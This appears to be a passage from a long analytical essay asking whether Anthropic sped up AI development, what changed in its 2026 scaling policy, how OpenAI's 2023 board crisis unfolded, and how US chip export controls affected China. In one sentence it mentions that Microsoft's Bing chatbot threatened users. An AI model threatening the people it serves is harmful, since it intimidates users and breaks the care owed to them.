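The estimate of three to five months looks too high. The best-documented effect is on ChatGPT, which OpenAI reportedly rushed out because of a rumour about a chatbot that Anthropic was withholding. Christiano and Habryka's estimates of how much ChatGPT's release brought general AI forward ranged from one to 16 weeks. If there was an even chance that OpenAI would have waited without the rumour, Anthropic's share is half of that, or half a week to eight weeks. There is no similar evidence for GPT-4. OpenAI released it on the same day that Anthropic released Claude, so OpenAI was not responding to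 a product already on the market.

In a 2023 podcast interview, Amodei defended Anthropic by saying "we didn't cause the big acceleration that happened late last year". He thought that Google's reaction might have mattered ten times as much as anything else, and added that Anthropic then worked hard to stay at the frontier. He was right about which company released what, but he had led the work on GPT-3, from which OpenAI developed ChatGPT.

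### The dispute over Claude 3

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than its rivals on most of the common tests. Some early supporters had thought Anthropic would never do this. Moskovitz, one of its first investors, believed it had a policy of not pushing the frontier forward, and so did a former executive of FTX, which had also invested early. Gwern spoke to Amodei in October 2022 and understood that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only its second-best ones, waiting for another company to go first.

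Anthropic had never published such a promise. One employee recalled a looser strategy of thinking carefully about each release. Anthropic sounded more ambitious in an investor presentation that leaked in April 2023, predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Gwern thought the two accounts might be compatible, since a company can keep its leading models private and release weaker ones.

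The misunderstanding, if it was one, bears on the pace of AI development as well as on Anthropic's honesty. A company that releases only second-best models puts little pressure on its rivals, although rumours about its research can still alarm them. People who supported Anthropic because they expected it to hold back had reason to think it would have little effect on the pace, but that reason no longer applied by 2024.

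The release of Claude 3 probably changed little. It came a year after GPT-4 and scored below a newer version of GPT-4 on some tests. One defender of the release argued that OpenAI could bring out its next model three months early only by cutting safety tests or product development, because it could not save much time on training a model that had to be better than Claude 3. The defender thought such cuts were unlikely, and guessed that any technical ideas rivals picked up from Claude 3 would bring advanced AI forward by three months at worst.

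OpenAI released GPT-4o ten weeks after Claude 3, and the Washington Post later reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests into about a week. Critics of Claude 3's release had feared this kind of rush, but OpenAI presented GPT-4o one day before Google's annual developer conference, so competition with Google seems at least as likely a reason for it. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

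There is more evidence that Anthropic sped up the development of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by moving the cursor and typing. OpenAI released a similar product three months later. In February 2025 Anthropic released the programming agent Claude Code, and OpenAI followed in April and Google in June. OpenAI was already developing agents before Anthropic released any, so it would have released some of these products soon anyway. But agents that write code can speed up AI research, so getting them even a few months earlier may matter more than Claude 3 did.

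### What did rivals copy?

The strongest evidence for a race to the top would be a safety practice that nobody else was developing when Anthropic introduced it and that rivals then adopted. The table compares three candidates.

| Practice | Anthropic's version | Rivals' versions | Other work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A published policy that ties precautions to a model's abilities | September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023; Google DeepMind, May 2024 | METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, helped to devise the idea |
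| Constitutional training, in which a model learns from written principles | December 2022 | Google tested a similar method in September 2023; OpenAI described training models on written safety rules in December 2024 | DeepMind had used 23 written rules to train Sparrow by September 2022 |
| Sparse autoencoders, a way to find the concepts that a neural network uses | October 2023 | Google DeepMind, April 2024; OpenAI, June 2024 | Another team had published the method a few weeks before Anthropic |

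Scaling policies are the best evidence of Anthropic's influence. Anthropic (2026) concludes that its Responsible Scaling Policy encouraged other companies to adopt similar ones, and notes that California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. But METR was already promoting such policies, with Karnofsky's help. The British government also asked leading companies to describe theirs before its summit in November 2023. Anthropic was lobbying British officials for the idea at the time, so it probably deserves some credit for that request. Without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would probably still have published some kind of safety policy by the next summit in May 2024, but perhaps without saying what would make them stop.

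Anthropic had less influence on whether the other two practices came about. Sparrow's rules show that DeepMind was already working towards training on written principles, although its method relied more on people to judge the model's answers. Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside neural networks, also predates Anthropic. Chris Olah, its best-known practitioner at Anthropic, had led such work at Google and OpenAI. The two papers on sparse autoencoders come close to what Merton called a multiple discovery, though both teams drew on Anthropic's earlier research. Without Anthropic, this work would probably have had fewer people and less computing power, and taken somewhat longer.

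Anthropic's own behaviour is easier to attribute to its policy. In May 2025 it switched on stronger protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, including classifiers, programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Karnofsky, who joined the company that year to work on the policy, believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to trick without something very like it. The work involved many departments with other priorities, and a published goal gave them a reason to cooperate. He was unsure whether it had been worth the effort. Anthropic says some other companies now use similar classifiers, but OpenAI had introduced its own monitor for such requests a month before Anthropic switched on its protections.

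Anthropic's effect on legislation is mixed. In 2024 it refused to support the original version of SB 1047, a California bill that would have let the state sue AI developers for inadequate precautions before any disaster. Anthropic wanted the state to act mainly after serious harm. Legislators weakened the bill, and Amodei then wrote to the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Some supporters considered the letter one of the most helpful things to happen to the bill, but the governor vetoed the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it, so it would very likely have failed without Anthropic's involvement too.

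Some defenders of Anthropic think critics are wrong to ask only whether it sped up AI. They compare the present with a world in which OpenAI and Google led alone, and doubt that those two companies would have worked as closely with the British government's AI safety institute or done as much research on how models misbehave. They also expect people who became rich through Anthropic to give very large sums to AI safety. Most of that money is still unspent, so it provides little evidence about Anthropic's effect so far.

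### Can one company hold back alone?

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains that Anthropic's original policy set out levels of capability and the protections each required. Anthropic promised to pause both development and release if it could not put those protections in place before reaching the next level.

Anthropic replaced this promise on 24 February 2026. Amodei and the board approved the new policy unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the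 weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models.

Anthropic gave other reasons as well:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Claude passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a large laboratory trial did not settle whether it was high.
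- The US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, so a warning from Anthropic was unlikely to lead to rules for everyone.
- Some of the precautions planned for later models might be impossible for one company. A RAND report on protecting models from the most capable governments described the necessary level of security as "currently not possible".

Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, wrote that a large voluntary pause had never been a central aim of such policies, and that he did not expect any frontier company to slow down significantly because of one. He thought some companies close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He also described a problem that outsiders could not easily see. Under the old promise, Anthropic might have to stop work if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, so its staff were under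 enormous pressure to conclude that the model had not. Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led them to make unreasonable decisions.

In the new policy, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises a delay in only two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors can make such a case for their models, Anthropic will wait until it can do the same. Under the first rule, Anthropic would take only as much care as its lead allows, like the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race when everyone's capability is public.

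The revision is weaker evidence about competition than it may seem. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer stops and careless ones continue, had not yet arisen. It withdrew the promise before having to keep it, so nobody found out how much a pause would have set Anthropic back or whether rivals would have paused too.

But the revision suggests a limit to the race to the top. Anthropic had considered the burden of its protections against weapons reasonable, and other companies had taken similar steps. It did not expect them to copy a pause that might last for years. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable protections. Companies evidently copy precautions more readily when the burden is small, but the founders' fourth premise requires them to copy burdensome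 ones too if AI becomes as dangerous as the founders expect.

### The view from the front

The founders made their argument before Anthropic had any models, but by late 2026 its models were at or near the top. On 11 November Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on Epoch's index, which combines many tests of ability, beating the record of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain equalled about four months of progress. Six days later Epoch reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Claude Fable 5.2.

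OpenAI could not have built its model in a week, so it was not copying Claude Fable 5.2. On this evidence, if Anthropic had not released its model, the public would have waited only about a week longer for a comparable one. But that assumes OpenAI would have worked just as fast without Anthropic. In Gan's model, removing one of four laboratories slows the others and delays superhuman science by 3.4 months.

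Public releases may also give the wrong impression of who is ahead. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies doubt their strongest unreleased models can ever be safe to release. If those models are far more capable than the public ones, a tie on Epoch's index is little evidence of how close the companies are. A company can also stay relevant to the race without releasing a model, because it can still use the model for research.

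A company that is a year behind can say that the models it is building already exist elsewhere, so stopping would change little except its own influence. The leader cannot make quite the same argument, because stopping would delay the next model by however long the second company needs to build it. If Anthropic and OpenAI are both well ahead of everyone else, each can say that the other would continue, but an agreement between them to stop would delay the next model until a third company caught up. Leading therefore supports Anthropic's claim that its conduct matters, but also makes it harder for Anthropic to dismiss its effect on the pace of development.

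Amodei seems to have accepted part of this. On 30 November 2026 he announced that Anthropic would delay its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a delay to training, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general release. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he could extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

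He still thinks stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable. But Ortutay reports that he now wants the law to block the training or release of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Until February, Anthropic had promised to do something similar on its own, but a law would bind its competitors too.

The delay is a small test of whether a leading company can wait without putting itself at a serious disadvantage. Anthropic had joined the stock market 11 days earlier, after raising $81 billion, and its shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. This is evidence against the idea that investors will punish any company that slows down, at least for a few weeks. Anthropic's rivals have had only a few days to respond. The six-week delay is much longer than Claude Fable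 5.2's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra, so if OpenAI does not slow down, the delay may change which company leads without delaying progress at the frontier.

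## Would AI have developed differently if OpenAI's board had kept Altman out?

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they distrusted Altman. Three years later, four of OpenAI's six directors, who had also come to distrust him, tried to remove him. They had the legal power to do so because the board of the OpenAI non-profit controlled the company that built ChatGPT. The directors owed their duty to the mission of making AGI benefit everyone, rather than to investors. In June 2023, Altman had said it was important that the board could fire him.

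Much of the evidence about what happened that November comes from Musk's lawsuit, which failed because he sued too late. The witnesses spoke under oath, but Musk's lawyers wanted to make Altman look dishonest, and several witnesses had a lot of money at stake. Sutskever's shares in OpenAI were worth about $7 billion when he testified, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

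### The five days

Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. In his testimony of 1 October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), he said he had been waiting until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". Three directors left during 2023, and that autumn he sent a 52-page memo to the three remaining directors who did not work at OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. In it, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent the memo by self-deleting email and did not tell Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions.

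On Thursday 16 November the four directors signed Altman's dismissal and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive (Field 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). They told Murati that evening. She called Microsoft the next day, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman, GeekWire reports.

The board dismissed Altman at noon on Friday and immediately announced that he had not been "consistently candid", without giving examples. Altman testified that he had told the directors this was "a terrible way to execute it" (Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). Greg Brockman, whom the board had removed as a director but kept as OpenAI's president, resigned that day, as did head of research Jakub Pachocki and a few other researchers.

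By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Over the weekend the directors talked to Altman about returning and to Anthropic about a merger. On Sunday they appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati, who by then was working to bring Altman back. That night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he was ready to hire Altman and key members of the team.

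On Monday most of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Gizmodo's *Former OpenAI Exec Explains Why He Tried to Do a Coup* counts 738 signatures, and Field counts more than 750. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed, three days after helping to fire Altman.

Late on Tuesday 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him, while Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left. Altman accepted an investigation and did not rejoin the board until March 2024.

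### Did the board want to slow AI down?

In December 2023 Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the dismissal was about a lack of trust, not AI safety, according to Fortune (2023). Later testimony is mostly consistent with this. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley described complaints from senior staff, lies and resistance to oversight, and said the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Murati called her own concerns "completely management related". None of them testified that they had wanted to halt development.

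Safety was part of the dispute, though, because the directors could not oversee it without accurate information. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared GPT-4 Turbo, a new, cheaper version of GPT-4, to skip an internal safety review. When a lawyer asked if she thought he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism. McCauley also worried about weak oversight because she expected the stakes for AI safety to rise.

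Toner had a more personal quarrel with Altman. In October 2023 she co-wrote a paper that compared Anthropic's approach to safety favourably with OpenAI's. She later said that Altman had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board, while they were already discussing whether to fire him (Fortune, 2024). Sutskever thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such a paper, and at one point supported removing her.

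The case against Altman was less thorough than the memo's length suggests. Most or all of Sutskever's screenshots came from Murati. He did not ask the lawyer involved about GPT-4 Turbo, and admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety review. He also repeated, without checking it, Murati's second-hand account of why Altman had left Y Combinator. When asked why he had not spoken to several of the people he named, he said it had not occurred to him.

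The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's dismissal for the new board and finished in March 2024. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the directors had acted because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that they had the right to dismiss Altman but that his conduct did not require it, and that they had acted hastily, without a full inquiry. OpenAI did not publish a full report. Shivon Zilis, who had left the board earlier in 2023, testified that this worried her more than anything else about the affair (Robertson, Lopatto and Field 2026, The Verge's live blog of the trial).

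If the directors did not object to the speed of OpenAI's research, keeping Altman out would not automatically have slowed it. Two months before he took the job, Shear had argued that the industry should slow down sharply. But when he accepted, he wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, and that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models.

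### If the staff had gone to Microsoft

In the simplest alternative, the directors refuse to resign and the employees carry out their threat. This nearly happened. On Sunday night Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits".

Microsoft could have hired a large part of OpenAI's staff. It estimated that matching employees' pay and promised shares would cost about $25 billion, or more than $30 million per employee. That was almost twice the $13 billion it had committed to OpenAI. Microsoft also had a licence to use OpenAI's models, which already ran in its data centres. Nadella testified that if OpenAI collapsed, the technology "all just doesn't disappear", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

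Four months later Microsoft did something similar on a small scale when it hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's 70 or so employees and paid about $650 million, mainly to license the company's models. Britain's competition authority treated the deal as a merger but allowed it. Inflection survived but stopped competing to build the best models. OpenAI's non-profit would probably have ended up in much the same position, owning GPT-4 and ChatGPT but lacking the people to improve them.

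Not everyone would have gone to Microsoft. Some employees later told Business Insider that they had never wanted to work there and had signed partly because colleagues pressured them. During the crisis, Murati asked Nadella for a public show of support so that OpenAI would not lose researchers "to Demis or Elon", meaning Google DeepMind and Musk's xAI. Nadella also feared that Altman and Brockman would start their own company.

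The move to Microsoft would probably have delayed OpenAI's researchers by a few months. They would have needed new contracts and access to their code, and the non-profit might have gone to court over what they could take with them. Progress at the frontier would have been delayed less, because Google and Anthropic were both about to announce models of roughly GPT-4's quality. Reasoning models might have been delayed the longest. OpenAI was ahead of its rivals on these, and Pachocki, who helped lead that research, had already resigned. But Microsoft had good reason to let him continue it, and DeepSeek was not far behind.

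Control of the technology would have changed much more. Microsoft, a listed company, would have employed the researchers, owned the chips and sold the products, and no non-profit board could have dismissed its chief executive. It is less clear whether Microsoft would have been more reckless than OpenAI. Large companies often have more to lose from a scandal, as Google's hesitation to release LaMDA shows, but Microsoft had released a Bing chatbot that threatened users.

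### If Anthropic had taken over

Sutskever testified in his deposition that on the Saturday, or possibly the Sunday, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which side had approached the other first. Dario and Daniela Amodei then joined a call with the board, in which Anthropic's leaders expressed excitement but raised practical difficulties. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. He remembered the other directors as much more favourable, and Toner as the most supportive. The talks ended almost at once.

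Toner confirmed under oath that the directors had discussed both a merger and making Dario Amodei chief executive. Field and Lopatto (2026) reported on The Verge's live blog that she called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options".

The idea had some basis in OpenAI's charter. Since 2018 OpenAI had promised to stop competing with another project, and start helping it, if that project shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. But Anthropic was behind OpenAI in November 2023, so the promise did not apply.

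Sutskever did not know what the practical difficulties were, but some are easy to guess. Microsoft got the right to approve any merger when it first invested in 2019, and GeekWire's account of the court documents suggests it could block one by itself. Microsoft would have had little reason to agree, since Amazon and Google had both just promised to invest billions of dollars in Anthropic. The merged company would also have needed Microsoft's data centres to keep ChatGPT running.

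The employees would have been an even bigger problem. They were threatening to resign over the loss of Altman, and Amodei had already fallen out with him. According to Sutskever's memo, Amodei had once wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Attempting a merger would therefore probably have sent most of the staff to Microsoft anyway, and left Anthropic with GPT-4 and the employees who preferred Amodei to Altman.

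Of the alternatives, a merger that kept the staff would have mattered most. It would have put the two best-known AI start-ups under leaders who, at the time, were promising to pause if their safety measures fell behind. Mergers of this kind also usually improve the outcome in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues.

The effect on pace is harder to predict. If the merged company had been as likely to make advances as the two laboratories combined, the average wait for the next advance would have stayed the same. Less competition might have slowed progress, while sharing chips and ideas might have sped it up. Given the views Amodei had held at OpenAI, he might have delayed releases more than research. But Google and Meta would have kept developing AI, and Altman would probably have found investors for a new rival.

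### If the board had prepared

The directors could also have removed Altman more carefully, by checking Sutskever's evidence, securing Murati's public support, telling Microsoft in advance and giving the staff examples of what Altman had done. Sutskever now thinks the process "was rushed" because the board was inexperienced. At the trial he also blamed poor legal advice, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

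The board needed Murati's support most, because she had supplied most of the evidence and the staff knew her and worked for her. But Toner testified that Murati was "strikingly unsupportive" after Altman's dismissal and never told her team that her own complaints had contributed to it. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and didn't realize that she could determine the outcome.

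Murati gave a different reason for changing sides. She testified that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", and that the board had not followed a process people could trust. If that was her real reason, a better process might have kept her support. Toner's account suggests that Murati might have wavered however well the board had prepared. Murati had less than a day to decide whether to lead a company whose founders were leaving, so her behaviour that weekend is a poor guide to what she would have done with a month's notice.

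Preparing for the dismissal would also have carried risks. The directors had four of the six votes, and would have lost their majority if one of them had changed sides. Anyone else they consulted could have warned Altman. Nadella might well have done so, since he trusted Altman and never accepted the board's explanation. The directors could have reduced this risk by suspending Altman during an investigation and dismissing him after it reported its findings. That would have given him time to organise a defence, but his supporters would have found it harder to complain that nobody had heard his side.

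For this plan to work, at least three things had to go right. It had to stay secret until the directors were ready, Murati or another respected executive had to defend the decision, and Microsoft had to accept it. If each had a 60 percent chance, given the ones before it, the plan would have had about a 22 percent chance of success (0.6³). These probabilities are guesses, but they illustrate how the board could have had a real chance and still have been likely to fail.

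Under Murati, OpenAI would probably have kept releasing products at about the same speed. She had overseen the launch of ChatGPT, and in a September 2022 list of complaints she had objected to constant changes of priority, which she thought caused chaos. Better management might even have made research faster. Raising money would have been harder without Altman, who testified in 2026 that OpenAI had raised about $175 billion in total. A less persuasive chief executive might have raised far less, and some of the rest would have gone to competitors.

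Some of it would probably have gone to Altman. Within a day of his dismissal, people were talking about a new company, and he was famous enough to raise money for one quickly. Keeping him out of OpenAI might have created another competing laboratory, much as the 2020 quarrel at OpenAI had produced Anthropic.

The clearest gain would have been stronger oversight. The directors would have shown that they could replace a chief executive who withheld information, and his successor would have had good reason to tell them about new products directly instead of letting them find out on Twitter. Sutskever might also have stayed, along with the safety team he led with Leike.

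### Could the directors have won?

A structural explanation of Altman's return is that the directors had legal control of OpenAI but did not control the computers and employees that made it valuable. Microsoft owned the computers, and the employees could resign. The employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because the crisis threatened an upcoming deal in which they would sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

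Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" and made the employees' threats to resign much more credible (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). A mass resignation might otherwise have scattered the researchers and slowed their work, but with the offer they could have continued almost unchanged at a company that the non-profit did not control.

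This affects how to interpret the best-known remark of the crisis. Sutskever testified that executives told the directors OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that letting this happen would be inconsistent with the company's mission. He said Toner replied that it would be consistent, and he thought she had put it even more directly. Many people took her reply as proof that the directors were willing to destroy the company to stop AI.

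Toner gave a less dramatic account in 2023, saying that the board fired Altman to strengthen OpenAI and make it better able to achieve its mission. She said a lawyer for OpenAI had tried to pressure her into reversing the decision, and stressed that OpenAI was a very unusual organisation in which the mission "comes first". That seems a fair description of the directors' duties, since a charity's board may have to let its business fail if the business no longer serves the charity's purpose. Even Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would fit its mission, though he was sure this was not such a case. Once Microsoft had offered to hire everyone, destroying OpenAI would have moved the work elsewhere without stopping it.

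In a 2024 podcast that Musk's lawyer played to the jury, Altman said that although the board had the legal power to fire him, "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure, according to *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026).

But the employees' reaction was not inevitable. Sutskever had not expected them to "feel strongly either way". He was badly wrong, but the directors had given them no reason to accept the decision. The staff heard that a popular and successful leader had not been candid enough about something unspecified, and then watched the company change its chief executive twice in three days. In their letter they complained specifically about the process. Investors might also have gone ahead with the share sale under a successor whom Microsoft supported, so in an orderly handover the employees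 could have had a financial reason to stay calm.

Sutskever's vote was decisive on 16 November, because without it the board would have split three against three. By Monday the board had only four members left and the other three could outvote him, so his change of mind was not decisive, though people often treat it that way. Observer reports that he described it as a "Hail Mary", a last desperate attempt to save the company. His signature mattered because he was the only director who was also a leading researcher at OpenAI, and once he had called for Altman's return, the others had almost no support inside the company.

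Each explanation is therefore right about a different part of the crisis. Until noon on Friday, the result depended heavily on how the directors prepared and what they told people. By Monday, with Microsoft's offer open and nearly every employee threatening to leave, the directors could only give way or lose almost all the staff. They still won two concessions when they gave way, as D'Angelo stayed on the board and Altman agreed to the investigation.

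### What the crisis changed afterwards

The crisis barely interrupted OpenAI's work. The company postponed its online store for customised chatbots from November 2023 to January 2024, and released GPT-4o in May 2024.

The new board was more noticeably different. Nadella and his colleagues discussed 14 possible directors with Altman, and Nadella opposed two because of their ties to Google and Amazon, Microsoft's competitors. He said he had proposed mostly business leaders because "I didn't think the challenge was safety". Toner and McCauley had long been interested in the risks of AI. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for AGI at OpenAI, testified that she was concerned their replacements lacked the same experience with safety. OpenAI later added Zico Kolter, a professor who studies the security of AI systems, to lead the board's safety committee.

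Many of the people involved in the crisis left within a year. Sutskever resigned in May 2024, and investors valued his new company, Safe Superintelligence, at $32 billion the following year. OpenAI disbanded his safety team shortly after he left and disbanded Campbell's team later in 2024. Murati left in September 2024 and founded another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, with several former colleagues. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in the spring, told Fortune in August 2024 that about half of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety there had gone.

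The crisis probably did more to cause Sutskever's departure than the other departures. He and Altman tried and failed to repair their relationship, although Sutskever said he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. Murati's complaints about Altman went back to 2022, and she testified that the problems continued after he returned, so she might well have left anyway. Leike objected to OpenAI's priorities and complained that his team lacked compute. OpenAI was already under strong commercial pressure before November 2023, but the crisis removed two directors who might have supported Leike.

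Critics also blame the crisis for OpenAI's conversion into a more ordinary company. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would abandon the structure that capped investors' profits, and it completed the change in October 2025. The non-profit kept a 26 percent stake and Microsoft received 27 percent.

OpenAI would have faced strong pressure to convert even if the board had never fired Altman. It needed far more money for chips than it did in 2019, and investors who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for it back if OpenAI did not convert within two years. The old cap on profits was also weaker than it sounded. When Microsoft first invested, its finance chief, Amy Hood, noted that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and doubted that it was very constraining.

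Still, the conversion needed the board's consent. Directors like Toner and McCauley could have refused it, or demanded a larger stake and firmer control for the non-profit. The new directors were at first willing to end the non-profit's control of the company, under the plan of December 2024. OpenAI abandoned that change in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so the non-profit still appoints the company's directors. If the old board had survived, it might have insisted on keeping control itself.

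## Have US export controls widened the gap between American and Chinese AI?

On 7 October 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT came out, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) barred companies from selling the most advanced AI chips to China without a licence. No other country could easily have replaced those chips, because American companies designed nearly all of the best ones. Without the controls, Chinese companies would have bought whatever chips they wanted and could afford.

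Supporters think the export controls are a major reason American companies still lead. Critics reply that the best Chinese models are only months behind. Both may be right, since the controls affect Chinese models only through the amount of compute Chinese companies have.

### Four years of changing rules

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explained to Congress that the 2022 rule applied only to chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their links to other chips. The rule stopped sales to China of Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training AI, and its successor, the H100. Nvidia responded by making the H800 for China, with the H100's processing power but less than half its link speed. For the next year, Chinese laboratories could legally buy this chip, which was nearly as good as the H100.

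BIS dropped the link-speed test in October 2023, which made the H800 illegal to sell to China. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15 percent of the H100's processing power but fast memory, so it is better at running finished models than at training new ones. The table shows the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could buy under each rule.

| Period | Best Nvidia chip legally on sale to China | Processing power compared with the H100 |
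| --- | --- | --- |
| Before October 2022 | A100 | 32% |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | H800 | 100%, with slower links |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 15% |
| April to July 2025 | Weaker chips only, after the US required a licence for the H20 | Below the H20 in memory and link speed |
| July 2025 to January 2026 | H20, after the US agreed to grant licences | 15% |
| From January 2026 | H200, for approved customers | 100%, with more memory |

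President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200, and BIS changed its licensing policy the next month. The H200 has less than half the processing power of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which remain off limits. But by then the Chinese government was also limiting imports. In July 2026 it planned to let companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy a limited number of H200s, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

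Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the three months to 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). About 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. But at $25,000 or more per chip, $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 100,000, so either most of the stockpile came from other sales or the 600,000 estimate is too high. If the estimate is even roughly right, part of China's chip shortage in late 2026 comes from Beijing's choice to hold back imports.

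### How much compute would Chinese companies have bought?

Nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have bought without the controls, but a rough estimate is possible from the number of chips in each country, how powerful they are, and the share of the world's supply that China would otherwise have bought.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million. Many of China's chips are H20s or domestic models. If the average chip in China does a third as much work as the average chip in the United States, China's total would equal about 1.5 million of the chips in the United States, and the United States would have 9.3 times as much compute.

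In November 2023 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, said that China and a few smaller markets affected by the controls had recently provided 20 to 25 percent of the company's data-centre revenue. The United States and China together have the equivalent of 15.8 million American chips. If chipmakers could not have produced more without the controls, and China had kept that share while the United States bought the rest, China would have had 3.2 to 4 million of them.

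| Scenario | US compute (millions of average US chips) | Chinese compute | US lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the controls | 14.3 | 1.5 | 9.3 times |
| No controls, China buys 25% | 11.9 | 4.0 | 3 times |
| No controls, China buys 20% | 12.7 | 3.2 | 4 times |
| No controls, China buys 15% | 13.5 | 2.4 | 5.7 times |
| No controls, China buys 10% | 14.2 | 1.6 | 9 times |

The controls cut China's compute by more than half if China would otherwise have kept its old share, but made almost no difference if its share would have fallen to 10 percent anyway. The estimate depends less on the assumption about chip quality. If Chinese chips are on average half as powerful as American ones, the US lead with the controls is 6.2 times, still well above three or four.

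China's share might well have fallen even without export controls, because American companies began spending so much on AI. Five of them together expected to spend more than $450 billion in 2026. To account for 20 percent of the two countries' combined spending, Chinese companies would have had to spend about $110 billion that year. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would spend about $53 billion on AI and cloud computing over three years, so China would have needed roughly six companies spending at that rate. But Alibaba made its plan when it could not legally buy the best chips, and it might have spent more if it had been able to.

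Chinese companies were willing to pay a lot for compute. In 2025 three of them ordered more than 1.3 million H20s for over $16 billion, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that favours tighter controls. That is about $12,000 per chip, or $82,000 for the processing power of one H100, which cost perhaps $30,000. The H20's fast memory explains some of the premium, but companies that could freely buy H100s would be very unlikely to have placed such an order. A counterfactual share of around 15 percent seems a reasonable middle guess, and it would mean that Chinese companies would have had about 55 percent more compute without the controls.

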